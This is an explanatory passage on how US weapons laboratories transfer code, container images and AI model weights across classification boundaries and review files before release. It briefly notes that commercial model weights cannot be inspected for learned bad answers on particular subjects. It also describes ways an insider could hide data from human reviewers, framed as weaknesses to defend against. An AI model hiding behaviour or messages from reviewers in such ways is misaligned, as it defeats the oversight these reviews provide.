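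The split also prevents over-classification, which here means treating harmless code as secret because of where somebody wrote it. A team whose program contains one classified model might find it easiest to do all its work on classified computers. Someone would then have to review every ordinary function before it could leave, and much of that code would probably never leave. If the team keeps the classified model in an extension, the rest can stay outside, where uncleared colleagues can work on it.

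This is inconvenient for anyone who finds a bug on the classified side. They can't repair the mirror, so they have to go to an unclassified computer, rewrite the fix without revealing the classified problem that exposed the bug, and push it. The inner team could guard against updates that break its extension by building on an older version of the base until it has tested the new one.

Autodiode was still incomplete in 2020. Its developers were ready to extend it to every higher-level network at Sandia, but some of those networks had no GitLab server to receive the copies. The developers also hoped to add large files, container images, and the discussions that programmers attach to bugs and proposed changes. Until then, programmers on the higher-level networks could read a change but not the discussion about it.

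The Defense Department has been automating similar work. Its information systems agency runs software development platforms at both unclassified and classified levels, and staff often moved data between them by burning CDs. The agency received approval to use an Amazon transfer system instead (Mohseni, 2025, *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*).

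### Sending without an answer

The arrival notice is missing at Livermore because nothing can travel back across a one-way link. In a common design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. In ordinary file transfer, the receiving computer confirms each stretch of data, and the sender repeats anything that goes unconfirmed. Confirmations can't return across a one-way link, so the system needs a server on each side. The outer server exchanges messages with the user in the normal way, then transmits the file without waiting for an answer, and the inner server collects what arrives.

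*The Secure Container Image Mirror*, a set of Sandia slides (Grzybowski and Morse, 2023), uses the two generals problem from computer science to explain the difficulty. Two armies are camped on opposite sides of a fort. They will win if both attack and lose if only one does. The generals can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

The first general sends a message proposing to attack at dawn. He can't safely attack until he knows it arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. But the second general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and needs a confirmation of that. No number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan did work, and that it used the fewest messages of any working plan. The general who sends the last message can't know whether it arrives, so he must attack either way. The other general must also attack either way, or the plan would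 fail whenever the enemy captured the messenger. The generals could therefore drop the last message and still have a working plan, which contradicts the assumption that the plan already used the fewest messages.

A one-way link is worse, because the second general can't reply, and replies would at least let the generals become fairly confident. But moving software is more forgiving than attacking a fort. The two sides don't have to act at the same moment, and if a file fails to arrive, an application usually just stays out of date for a while. So a system can work well without certainty if failures are rare and somebody eventually notices them.

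The Sandia mirror moves container images, which package an application with the libraries and settings it needs to run. Grzybowski and Morse's team hosts applications for other groups on two networks, which the slides call only Network 1 and Network 2. The team wanted the same versions on both, with as little human work as possible.

On Network 1, half of the mirror monitors the store where teams keep their images. It finds images whose names match rules in a configuration file and checks a database to see whether it has already dealt with them. It then uses a scanner to find known vulnerabilities in the image. The scanner draws on outside sources and grades each vulnerability as low, medium, high or critical. Each rule sets the highest grade it allows, and an image with a worse vulnerability stays on Network 1. The rules also need a setting for vulnerabilities whose grade is unknown.

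If the image passes, the mirror saves it as an archive and adds a metadata file with its name, its identifiers and the address where it belongs on Network 2. It also computes a keyed checksum for each of the two files. An ordinary checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. If the file changes by accident, the number will almost certainly change too. But somebody who alters the file on purpose can simply calculate a new one. A keyed checksum also depends on a secret key. If the key is K and the file is m, the sender computes

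t = HMAC(K, m)

and sends t along with m. HMAC is a standard method for combining the two. The other half of the mirror, on Network 2, has the same key and repeats the calculation. If its answer differs from t, then either the file has changed or the sender didn't have the key.

This matters because other people use the same transfer service and could upload something, by accident or on purpose. The half on Network 2 checks the service for new packages, picks out those with the right prefix and verifies their checksums. It then puts each image in the same location it had on Network 1, creating the location if necessary.

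The mirror also counts its attempts to upload each image, up to a maximum. These attempts seem to cover only the upload to the transfer service on Network 1, which can report an error. The mirror can't retry after a loss on the link itself, because it isn't notified of the loss.

By 2023 the mirror served six teams and had moved hundreds of images. The median transfer took about three and a half minutes when the link was working normally, but a transfer could take up to two and a half days when the link was degraded. The team had listed corrupted data as a possible problem but had not seen any on arrival, and no keyed checksum had failed to match. However, a checksum can only test a file that arrives, and some images were lost because of trouble with the image store on Network 1, according to the slides. That store was the weakest part of the system, taking an average of seven hours to restore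 after an error and once taking 16.

The long delays also show that repeated attempts to send a file work better when they are spread out. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability pⁿ. With p at one in ten, three attempts would all fail only once in a thousand times. But attempts in the same hour aren't independent, because a link that stalls for two days would block all of them. For this reason, Grzybowski and Morse planned to have the mirror upload images again from time to time.

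Numbering the packages would help too. If package 18 arrived without package 17, the inner half would detect the gap. But it couldn't request the missing package, so a person would have to go to the other network and resend it.

### What the laboratories check on entry

Most of the checks that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has published concern the sender. The service confirms that the person has an account, a valid credential and a connection from a registered computer on site. It treats every file as a string of bytes and passes the contents through unchanged. The laboratory makes users responsible for keeping out malicious software and for making sure that the file is what they meant to copy. Users were already responsible for malicious software under the manual from the early 2000s.

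A careful user can vouch for a file they wrote themselves, but vouching for a modern simulation code such as ARES is much harder. The programmer who sends it in also sends in code from dozens of libraries, and can't have read them all. They can scan the archive for known viruses, but a scan won't find a few lines written specifically to spoil a calculation. Livermore may well run its own scans, but making the user responsible still leaves the decision about what enters to someone who wants the file to arrive and is probably in a hurry.

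Sandia has published more about its checks on software. Warren (2018) explains in *Containers on Production HPC Systems* that staff mostly built containers on unclassified networks and then moved them to classified ones through automated transfers. The transfers worked best for containers of 5 to 10 gigabytes, and users had to compete for the service. Transfer policies applied to executable programs and code. Sandia's cybersecurity staff also had to approve the use of containers on both kinds of network.

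But the approval covered a container's components more than the container itself. A container that used an operating system and applications already approved by Sandia needed no further software approval. This is sensible, since reviewing every new build would defeat the purpose of automated transfer. It also leaves the team responsible for its own code, which is the part that changes most often.

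Warren also listed controls that apply after the container arrives. Sandia ran containers with Singularity, a container program for shared supercomputers, and used monitoring software to record what the containers did. Singularity also needed attention because parts of it ran with higher privileges than an ordinary user has. Monitoring could catch a container that tried to read another user's files, but it would be much less likely to catch one that read only its own input and returned a slightly wrong answer.

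The container mirror's vulnerability threshold has a similar gap. It compares the contents of an image with published lists of flaws, so it can catch an old library with a known security hole but not malicious code that nobody has reported. The keyed checksum wouldn't catch that code either. It shows that the package came from the mirror and arrived unchanged, so it would still be correct if an attacker had tampered with the image before the mirror collected it.

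Integrity is the easiest property to check. Warren considered even an MD5 checksum good enough for container transfers. MD5 is a reasonable way to detect a damaged file, but attackers can now construct two different files with the same checksum.

Automation also changes who effectively decides what enters. Someone with an account on both sides chooses each file to send through Livermore's directories, whereas Autodiode transfers every push to the outside repository. Unless the team restricts who can push, or requires a second programmer to approve each change, anyone who can edit the unclassified project can put code on the classified network without using the transfer system directly. Fast mirroring helps a team deliver urgent repairs, but it also brings in mistakes just as quickly.

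An outside repository is at least a good place to check code, because many people can review it there, including those without clearances, and the tests can run on cheap machines. If the inner copy is an exact mirror, the findings also apply to it. A laboratory that let people edit the inner copy would lose that benefit. The review must happen before the push, however, because Autodiode's published design has no step in which a person on the classified side accepts the new version.

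### Commercial AI weights

In 2025 Los Alamos took in a new kind of data, the weights of a commercial AI model. That January, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement under which OpenAI would install its latest reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that had opened the year before. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share the machine, and Los Alamos would move it to a classified network.

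OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model". It also promised careful review of how the laboratories used the model for nuclear security, with advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers who held clearances.

Neither announcement explains how the weights would travel. The best public account is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting Los Alamos in January 2026. According to Keating, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases.

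It is less clear whether the weights or the computer crossed the boundary first. Vox dates Venado's move to the secure network to August, three months after the briefcases. But Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3 "after moving to a classified network earlier this year", which could suggest that the computer moved first. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), published on 8 May, indicates that the move was already under way or about to begin. The laboratory's spring 2026 magazine, *The knowledge issue* (2026), reports that OpenAI's models began running on Venado "about a year ago", which fits Vox's date for the delivery.

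The weights reached Los Alamos by hand. On Vox's dates, OpenAI would have installed them on Venado while it was still unclassified, and the laboratory would then have moved the machine into classified use, as Livermore did with El Capitan. In that case, the weights may never have passed through a file transfer service. If Venado had already moved by May, somebody must have brought the briefcases to a classified computer and loaded the weights there.

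Size may have been one reason. OpenAI hasn't published the size of o3, but a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up 2 terabytes. That is twice the capacity of Livermore's one-way link, though the laboratory's tape service could handle it. Sending a large model by the usual route would be inconvenient, but that alone doesn't explain the armed guards.

Secrecy better explains the briefcase and the guards. They were protecting OpenAI's secret, not the government secrets that the classification boundary exists to protect. In most inward transfers, the file isn't secret, and it wouldn't matter much if somebody copied it on the way. But the weights of a leading commercial model are worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments. A service like Livermore's would first place them on an unclassified server, and OpenAI would have to trust everyone who could get into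 it. The company avoided that server by carrying the weights in a briefcase.

Once the weights are on the classified machine, the laboratory's security measures largely serve OpenAI's interests too. Clearances, need-to-know restrictions and the lack of an internet connection make both the model and the weapons data harder to steal. OpenAI still has to trust the laboratory's administrators, who would normally be able to read anything on the machine's disks.

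The laboratory also has to trust OpenAI, because weights are very hard to inspect. A programmer can read source code, at least in principle, but reading a trillion numbers reveals almost nothing about what the model will do. A vulnerability scanner may find flaws in the software that runs the model, and it can check for file formats that allow program code to be hidden among the weights, but it can't detect whether the model has learned to give bad answers on particular subjects. The laboratory can test the model's behaviour before relying on it, but no set of tests will cover every question a weapons designer might ask.

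Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on" the model. People at the laboratories use it from their desktop computers much as people outside use a chatbot. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirmed that its reasoning models were serving researchers from all three laboratories on Venado. The company had also signed a memorandum with the Energy Department to explore further projects.

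A model on an isolated computer doesn't change until somebody brings in a replacement, whereas an AI company can update the model its ordinary customers use overnight. On Venado, each new model presumably requires another delivery, with its own arrangements for protecting the weights and testing the model's behavior.

Los Alamos has also built AI tools on its classified network. One of them, Terrier, helps weapons researchers search more than two million documents, some from the Manhattan Project. Language models summarise the documents and pick out keywords, and researchers make requests through a chatbot. The laboratory says the constraints of the classified network made Terrier hard to develop. The team also had to ensure that users could see only files for which they had the right clearance and a need-to-know. Otherwise, a model with access to every document could expose one physicist's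 work to another.

According to Vox, moving Venado onto a classified network cut off several unclassified projects, and this was a major reason for planning two new machines, Mission and Vision. One will serve weapons research and the other less sensitive science. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (July 2026) put full deployment in 2027 and 2028, with only a first server, for testing, due in summer 2026, when Vox had expected both machines.

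The Defense Department is bringing in commercial models too. In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to deploy their AI on its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026).

The weapons laboratories also want models trained on their own classified data. Sandia Lab News (2025) reported that by late 2025 the three laboratories had built a prototype using federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares changes to the model instead of the data. Si Hammond, a director in the programme that paid for it, said that NNSA would need to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". To do this, the laboratories would bring in training code, and perhaps a commercial model's weights, as unclassified files. The new weights could contain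 traces of Restricted Data, and a reviewer would have no practical way to check them for it before letting them out.

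## Reviewing files before they leave

Two derivative classifiers must read a file and agree that it contains nothing classified before it can leave Livermore's classified network. After this review, operators carry the file to the unclassified side on tape. The tape transfer alone takes one to two hours, far longer than an entire inward transfer over the one-way link.

### What a derivative classifier decides

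The Atomic Energy Act gives the Department of Energy control of Restricted Data for the whole US government, according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The department decides which information is classified and records its decisions in classification guides. Derivative classifiers apply those guides to particular documents and files rather than deciding for themselves whether a fact would be dangerous to publish. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) describes their task as determining whether a document contains information that is in substance the same as something a guide lists as classified.

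The federal rules for this work are in *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR). RD is Restricted Data, and FRD and TFNI are related categories of nuclear information. Classifiers may work only in subjects they know, and they must base each decision on a guide, an official bulletin, or a document that already has a classification mark on each part.

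If no guidance covers the information, the classifier can't decide. The question goes to the department's director of classification, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance applies. If none does, the director has to report a first ruling within 90 days of receiving the document. In the meantime, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret Restricted Data, so a physicist with a new result could have to treat it as secret for three months before learning that it is unclassified.

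The Department of Energy's current order, *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), requires each classifier to have a written appointment that names the subjects and offices they cover. At Los Alamos, candidates need a Q clearance and a nomination from their managers, and they must pass a test that they retake every two years. Nearly all are senior scientists or engineers, so most presumably review files on top of another job.

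Applying the guides takes judgement. Sinkula warns that a fact may be classified even if no guide mentions it, and tells classifiers to apply the stricter topic when two fit equally well. Classifiers should also consider how someone would use the information and what a reader could infer from it. Because the guides are hard to interpret, only derivative classifiers may hold them in full, so a programmer who wants to know whether a file can leave has to ask one.

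Facts that are harmless separately can be classified when combined. The regulations call this association when a few particular facts together make a classified statement, and compilation when a large number of similar items becomes classified because of how somebody selected or arranged them, or because the set is complete. Los Alamos classifiers also learn the "Keystone Principle", which forbids dividing classified information into pieces that are each unclassified. The principle is hard to enforce when people review one file at a time. A user might send out one harmless table a week for a year, and the classifier who approves the last table may never have seen the first.

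When derivative classifiers pass a file, they are determining that it was already unclassified, because they can't declassify anything. Declassifying a document takes two reviewers who know the subject, and the second must hold a separate appointment as a derivative declassifier. Classifiers can't pass a fact just because it is already on the internet, since published information may still be classified.

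Much of what a classified computer produces never needs this review. Under the regulations, a user can keep a result as a working paper, marked at the highest classification level it might contain. A classifier has to review it only when it leaves the group that produced it, when somebody files it permanently, or when it is more than 180 days old. Many unclassified results probably stay on classified computers because nobody has needed them elsewhere.

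### One file's way out of Livermore

Suppose a programmer working on El Capitan finds a bug in an unclassified code and writes a 30-line fix on the classified side. They could retype the fix on an unclassified computer, but to send the file itself, they need permission and two people to review it.

Most users can't send files out. Anything they put in the outgoing directory on the classified server stays there. A user can get an outward account if their division leader or department head approves an exception, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory closes the account unless the user renews it every year. The request form, the lab's *File Interchange Service (FIS)*, also assigns the user to a pool of classifiers for one year unless the approver chooses another date. The expiry dates prevent people who have changed jobs from keeping a permission they no longer need.

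The programmer copies the repair into the outgoing directory and then has to contact a classifier from their pool. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the two usually begin by discussing what the file contains. This conversation is also a useful security check, because someone who had stolen the programmer's password and token could submit a file but would then have to persuade one of the programmer's colleagues to review it.

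Every classifier in a pool must be able to judge any file that the pool's users submit, and can review files only from those users. So a user can't take a file about radiation transport to an expert on electronics, or try one pool after another until someone approves it. But a user can still pick the most lenient classifier in their own pool, since they all have equal authority.

The classifier logs in to the transfer server, where a program called ADCTOOL lists the waiting files. One command puts a file in a review area where the programmer can neither see nor change it. Without this step, the programmer could show the classifier a harmless file and swap it for another before the operators wrote the tape. The classifier sends a copy to another classified computer and reads it there in a text editor, while the original stays in the review area.

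A second classifier then has to confirm the decision. The first can send them the file or show it on screen. The second classifier may notice something the first missed, and a single dishonest classifier who follows the procedure can't release a secret without someone else seeing it. Checking the file on the first classifier's screen is quicker but probably less reliable, because the first classifier controls the scrolling and may already have given an opinion.

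If both classifiers find the file unclassified, the first marks it "pass". ADCTOOL moves the file to a collection area and records the result in a log that the programmer can read. Operators write the file to tape and carry the tape to the unclassified side, where the programmer collects the file.

If the file fails, ADCTOOL deletes it and overwrites the disk space it occupied. Ordinary deletion usually leaves the data on the disk until something else replaces it. Leftover secrets would be especially risky on this server because it prepares files for the unclassified side.

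Only text files can go this way. Classifiers have to fail any binary file, one that a person can't read in a text editor, such as a compiled program. Our programmer can send the repair as source code but not the program built from it. They also can't pack a whole project into a compressed archive, as they might on the way in. A short repair is therefore fairly easy to send out, but a large code is very tedious. Designated classifiers review images and movies through a special process.

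### Text that a reader can't see

Even a text file may contain text the reader can't see. In the early 2000s, Livermore Computing gave classifiers a viewing program called MOLE to deal with this.

A line can be hidden by ending it with a carriage return but no line feed. The carriage return moves the cursor back to the start of the line, and without a line feed to move it down, the next line prints on top. A reader using MORE, a common viewer at the time, would see only the second line, but both would cross the boundary. MOLE counted the hidden lines when it opened a file, displayed each one in its proper place and rang a bell. The manual's example is a file of 110 lines, eight of them hidden.

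These lines can be harmless. For example, a program that prints a progress counter and keeps overwriting it can leave hundreds of them in a log.

MOLE also looked for characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. If they made up less than 1% of the file, it counted them and rang the bell for each. If they made up more, it reported that the file wasn't text and didn't try to display it.

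Livermore's current instructions tell classifiers to use a text editor and don't mention MOLE. Many editors show a stray carriage return as a symbol or start a new line, so a special viewer may matter less than it did.

Reading files works much better against mistakes than against a determined insider. Neither MOLE nor an editor would reveal a message hidden in ordinary characters. For example, a user could encode a message by changing the last digit of each of 10,000 measurements in a table. The table would look normal, but those digits can carry about 4 kilobytes, or a page or two of text. To find the message, somebody would have to recompute the numbers or already suspect the user.

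### Files judged in advance

Livermore's classifiers used to have less of this reading to do. The laboratory's older system had four review categories. Two are still in use, NEED for people authorised to send files out and DENY for everyone else. The other two were DUSA ("Designated Unclassified Subject Area") and ADMIN, for administrative information. Judging by their names, the laboratory had decided in advance that certain subjects and kinds of paperwork were harmless. It also issued "permits" that reduced the review of some files.

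The rules had become stricter after the Wen Ho Lee case, and by the time of the manual Livermore had suspended both categories. It had also ended permits to improve security. Livermore Computing was restoring outward transfers to one part of the laboratory at a time, as each part found classifiers for its pool and revised its policy.

Even when a subject has been approved in advance, somebody still has to decide whether a particular file belongs to it. If nobody else reads the file, the user makes that decision, and a file named as a staff rota could contain anything.

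Los Alamos still uses designated unclassified subject areas for publications. According to Sinkula, papers in these areas are the only documents about the laboratory's activities that can reach the public without a review by its Classification Office. This seems more defensible than Livermore's old arrangement, because the subject of a research project is easier to settle in advance than the contents of a file that somebody copies from a weapons computer.

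The Department of Energy also allows a shortcut for printed output. If a program produces consistent output, a classification officer can determine that its output is always unclassified, or always classified at a certain level. Users can rely on that decision until somebody adds or changes a field, which requires a new review. This would work well for a report that lists only how long each job ran and how many processors it used, but badly for physics results, because a column of pressures can be unclassified in one run and classified in the next.

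### The Defense Department's trusted download

Defence contractors also need to take unclassified files off classified computers. The Defense Department's procedure for them, called trusted download, relied more on detailed instructions and less on an independent reader than Livermore's does. The Defense Security Service's *Trusted Download* sets out the version in use after 2006.

The reviewer was a "knowledgeable user", an expert on the data who knew the classification guides and had training from the contractor's security staff. The reviewer could apparently be the person who wanted the file. The agency approved five formats: plain text, web pages and three types of image. A contractor could use other formats only if the government customer accepted the extra risk in writing.

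The instructions describe several ways an ordinary office file could hide information. In a slide presentation, one object could cover another, so the reviewer had to separate grouped objects, step through them one by one, and move or recolour any that weren't visible. A word-processor file could contain comments, tracked changes, or deleted text that the program had kept to save time. A GIF could have several frames, and some viewing programs didn't show them all.

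Classified data could also leave in the unused disk space after the end of a file. Disks store files in fixed-size blocks called clusters. If each cluster is 4,096 bytes, a 10,000-byte file needs three of them, or 12,288 bytes, which leaves 2,288 bytes of "slack space" at the end. Some older operating systems, including Windows 95, could fill that space with data from the computer's memory, some of which might be classified. Contractors with these systems had to use an approved copying method. Everyone had to copy files onto new disks or tapes, so that no data from an earlier use could leave with them.

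The Windows instructions banned executable programs. A reviewer could read the source code instead, and somebody could recompile it outside. The Unix instructions allowed an exception if the source code was classified but the compiled program wasn't. The reviewer then had to inspect the program's raw bytes to make sure nothing classified had survived compilation.

The agency described only one method as "SAFE": print the file, read the paper, and scan it into the unclassified computer. Printing removes data that a reader can't see, such as the contents of slack space or comments that only appear in a menu. Surprisingly, reviewers could pass a large printout after reading 20% of it, though they had to read all of an electronic file. If one page of a 500-page printout were secret and the reviewer read 100 pages at random, they would miss the secret page 80% of the time.

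The procedure is now called assured file transfer, and the agency is now the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020) lists the same five formats. According to DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, two authorised people must now be physically present throughout any transfer to a lower classification level. Livermore also requires two people, and both review the file, whereas under the DCSA rule the second person might only watch the first.

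### An unclassified file is not yet a public one

Once the repair reaches the unclassified network, the programmer can use it there, but the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory form says files still need a separate review before they leave the laboratory. Under the regulations in eCFR, only the director of classification or an official with delegated authority can review potentially classified nuclear information for public release; an ordinary derivative classifier can't. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified* also requires a formal review before staff release information to the public, Congress, or any other wide or unknown audience.

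The extra review before publication makes sense because a secret on an internal network reaches fewer people than a published one, and the laboratory has some chance of finding and deleting the copies. Derivative classifiers also don't check for everything that could make an unclassified file unsuitable for release. Sinkula bars them from reviewing for export controls or personal information in that role.

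At Los Alamos, a web page for the internal yellow network needs review by only one derivative classifier. A page for the public usually goes through an online system called RASSTI. *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles* (Templeton, 2021) describes the steps for authors at one Los Alamos centre. The author uploads the article and names a derivative classifier and a line manager, who must be different people, to review it. The Classification Office then does its own review and assigns a release number. Software has to meet additional department requirements before release.

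Authors give the reviewers a deadline, but Templeton's guide has no standard turnaround time. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *PrePublication Review* gives estimates for the agency's own reviews, but it covers unofficial writing, so its times are only a rough guide to what a weapons laboratory would need.

| Step | Published time |
|---|---|
| Livermore, inward transfer by one-way link | 10 to 15 minutes |
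| Livermore, outward tape after the review | 1 to 2 hours |
| Energy Department, checking whether existing guidance applies | Up to 30 days |
| Energy Department, first ruling on new information | Up to 90 days |
| DIA, short items such as articles and slides | Up to 15 business days |
| DIA, technical items such as data and charts | Up to 20 business days |
| DIA, manuscripts and other long items | About 30 to 90 business days |

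Consulting other agencies adds more time. When the Energy Department's intelligence office consults another agency, that agency has 15 days to reply, according to the department's *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process*.

The table doesn't include the time it takes to find two classifiers and get them to read the file, which matters most to a programmer repairing a code. The classifiers might read a 30-line repair in ten minutes, but if both are in meetings until tomorrow, the review can't start until then. This gives programmers a good reason to do as much debugging as possible outside.

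### How far to trust the readers

Much simulation output is dull and tiring to read. MOLE showed up to 40 lines on a screen, so a log of 10,000 lines would fill 250 screens. At five seconds a screen, a classifier would need about 20 minutes to read it, and few people would read the last screen as carefully as the first. A log of this size is modest for a simulation, and some output is too large for anyone to read.

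There may also be too few qualified people. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022) describes a long staff shortage in the Classification Office at Los Alamos. A 2017 evaluation found that the office didn't have enough people to train and keep track of its derivative classifiers. In 2019, survey respondents still described the office as overworked and understaffed. By August 2021, the department considered the staffing sufficient. Los Alamos had also reclassified the analysts' job as technical, which attracted more experienced scientists and engineers.

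The inspectors had been investigating an employee who reviewed documents as a derivative classifier without being one. A manager had shown the employee an unofficial list that included the employee's name, and the employee believed that a course on classifying email had qualified them. An authorised reviewer later checked the five documents and found that the employee had marked them all correctly.

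No secret got out, but the case showed that internal documents didn't have to go through the laboratory's online review systems, which offered users a list of authorised classifiers. Many of these documents also could not be selected for the yearly check of classification decisions. Livermore's transfer service has a better safeguard against this mistake, because ADCTOOL blocks classifiers from a pool's files once their membership has expired.

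Classifiers can also be too cautious, because carelessly passing a secret may bring criminal penalties, while wrongly stopping a file mostly wastes other people's time. The Department of Energy tries to reduce this imbalance by protecting classifiers from penalties for errors based on a reasonable reading of the guides. Los Alamos counts over-classification as an error, and users can challenge a decision without fear of retribution. But the rules still favour the stricter choice in doubtful cases, and a programmer with a deadline will probably cut a disputed table rather than appeal to headquarters.

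It helps if users ask a classifier before they create a file, because the classifier can suggest leaving out the one column that would make it fail review. Diana Hollis, who built the classification team at Los Alamos, told the laboratory that her staff had got across the message "that we're not the police". She wants employees to come "early and often with questions".

The hardest weakness to fix is that the classifier relies on the submitter to explain the file. Suppose a file contains three columns of numbers, labelled t, r and p. They could be the time, radius and pressure of the shock in a Sedov blast wave, the public test problem that LULESH solves, or they could come from a weapon calculation. The input deck would show which, but it isn't in the file.

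A suspicious classifier could test the explanation in a few minutes with a calculator, because the shock's radius in a Sedov blast grows by about 32% every time the elapsed time doubles. Most files can't be checked with such a simple formula, and most people will reasonably believe a colleague. But a classifier who knows the subject may notice that the pressures are far too high for the problem the user described.

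An honest user can mislead a classifier too. A user who picks the wrong file from a directory of similarly named files will describe the one they meant to send, and the description will be innocent. A second reader who hears the same description is likely to miss the same secret. If each reader missed one secret in 20, both would miss only one in 400 if their mistakes were unrelated, but more if both relied on the same wrong description.

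## Output that is too large to read

Livermore's outward review depends on two people reading the file. They can read a 30-line repair, but a large simulation can produce more output in one night than anyone could read in a lifetime.

One terabyte of plain text is about a trillion characters, or about 330 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. A classifier who read a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 2,800 years to read it, and the second classifier would need just as long. Simulation output can easily exceed a terabyte. The unclassified ARES run on El Capitan had 97.5 billion cells, so storing ten 8-byte numbers for each cell would take 7.8 terabytes for a single moment of simulated time.

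Sampling doesn't help much if the secrets are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the 330 million pages are secret and a classifier spends a full working year reading 120,000 pages at random. The chance of missing every secret page is

(1 − 1,000/330,000,000)^120,000 ≈ 70%.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that a reader would recognise a secret page. One page of pressures may mean nothing on its own, even though the whole file shows how a weapon part changes shape.

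Software can read much faster than people. In February 2026 Sandia Lab News described work on an AI tool to flag sensitive information in digital part designs before they go to the classification office. The Defense Department has a similar interest because manual classification there takes millions of hours of labour, according to Gelbard and Hamilton in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*. Sandia's tool won't replace the normal review, though, and screening a terabyte with software would still leave too much review work for people. If a program wrongly flagged only one harmless page in 1,000, reviewers would have 330,000 pages to check, which is nearly three years' work. They also wouldn't see any secrets the program missed.

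### A label for unread paper

The laboratories had more output than they could review long before they stored data in terabytes. In the late 1950s, weapons scientists checked their calculations on printouts, and there was too much paper to lock in office safes. The Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Energy Department, devised a handling rule called PARD ("protect as restricted data"). *Lee Data Constraints Unclear* (Hoffman, 2000) describes scientists filling several boxes a week with printouts in the 1960s and 1970s. When the boxes in the halls became a fire hazard, scientists started putting them out once a week for guards to wheel to an incinerator.

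A 1995 Los Alamos security manual defined PARD as a way to handle numerical output from classified computers that people could not readily recognise as classified or unclassified. The manual attributed this difficulty to "the high volume of output and the low density of potentially classified data", according to *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified* (Broad, 2000). Scientists could leave this output on their desks overnight instead of locking it in a safe, and they didn't have to record its disposal. But it had to stay inside the laboratory's secure areas.

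Los Alamos also ranked computer files on a scale that went up to 9. Unclassified files were at level 3, PARD at 5, Confidential Restricted Data at 6 and Secret Restricted Data at 9.

PARD was defensible while it applied to paper. The weapons complex had to guard output that nobody had read, and it didn't have enough safes for all of it. The paper's bulk also offered some protection. A box of 2,500 pages holds about 7.5 megabytes at 3,000 characters a page, so a thief would have had to carry out more than 130 boxes to steal a gigabyte.

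Los Alamos then extended the label to electronic files. Ray Holmer, an Energy Department cybersecurity official, told Hoffman that the department had never intended this. A gigabyte of electronic files could fit in a pocket, so bulk no longer protected them. The shortage of safes no longer mattered either, because a computer approved for Secret Restricted Data can fully protect one more file at almost no cost.

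The ranking was harder to defend. Nobody had examined the files marked PARD, yet Los Alamos ranked them below even Confidential Restricted Data, as if someone had checked and found little of importance. An unread file could belong at level 3 or level 9. Even a file with few secrets for its size is still a risk, because a thief who copies it can search it for years. Both sides in the Wen Ho Lee case agreed that the PARD files he copied contained nuclear secrets.

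People at the time disagreed about what the label meant. Holmer said it protected data that the department knew was classified but lacked the resources to sort, in which case level 5 was too low for the whole category. Bob Clark, a physicist who had worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos, said that nobody put the PARD stamp on anything "really secret". That would mean the system relied on scientists to remove the secrets before stamping output that, by the manual's definition, they couldn't readily sort.

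The Energy Department tightened the PARD rules in August 1999 and ordered the laboratories to eliminate the category by 30 June 2002. Los Alamos and Livermore had asked for that much time to classify the old data and copy it onto media such as compact discs. By April 2000, a Los Alamos spokesman said that nobody had created new PARD in years.

### Secret until somebody reads it

The simplest replacement for PARD is to treat everything on a classified computer as classified until a reviewer finds otherwise. Holmer told Hoffman that this had always been the department's policy. But he conceded that the department couldn't legally call data classified before a review.

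These two statements are compatible if the policy is only a rule for handling files. An unread file either contains Restricted Data or doesn't, and a temporary mark changes only how people must guard it. PARD was also a handling rule, but it put unread files in the middle of the scale instead of at the top.

Under current instructions from Sandia National Laboratories, staff who are unsure about a file mark it as a working paper at "System High", the highest classification for which the computer is approved, until somebody reviews it.

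This works well as long as the file can stay on the classified system. Suppose a physicist tests a new compiler by running a Sedov blast wave on a classified machine and gets a terabyte of output. The physics is public, but the physicist still has to protect the file as Secret Restricted Data. If an uncleared colleague wants the results, the physicist can run the same problem on an unclassified machine, because reviewing the original file would take 2,800 years.

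That isn't possible if the problem is too large for any outside machine. A reviewer could then read the code and input deck and conclude that their output must be unclassified. But the reviewer would also have to know that the file came from that run and that nobody had added anything to it. A second person could repeat the run and compare checksums, but large parallel programs often give slightly different answers each time because the processors add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The checksums would then differ even if nobody had tampered with the file.

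Some judgement by origin seems unavoidable even for files that stay inside. The Department of Energy's August 2026 order requires staff to review all newly created nuclear weapon data for the remaining Sigma need-to-know labels. Nobody can read every number in a large simulation, so reviewers presumably look at what the code calculates and which device the input deck describes.

A high default avoids underprotecting unread files, but it makes the mark less informative, because a harmless list of running times gets the same mark as the output of a warhead simulation. People who see "Secret" on trivial files every day may take it less seriously.

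### Releasing a summary

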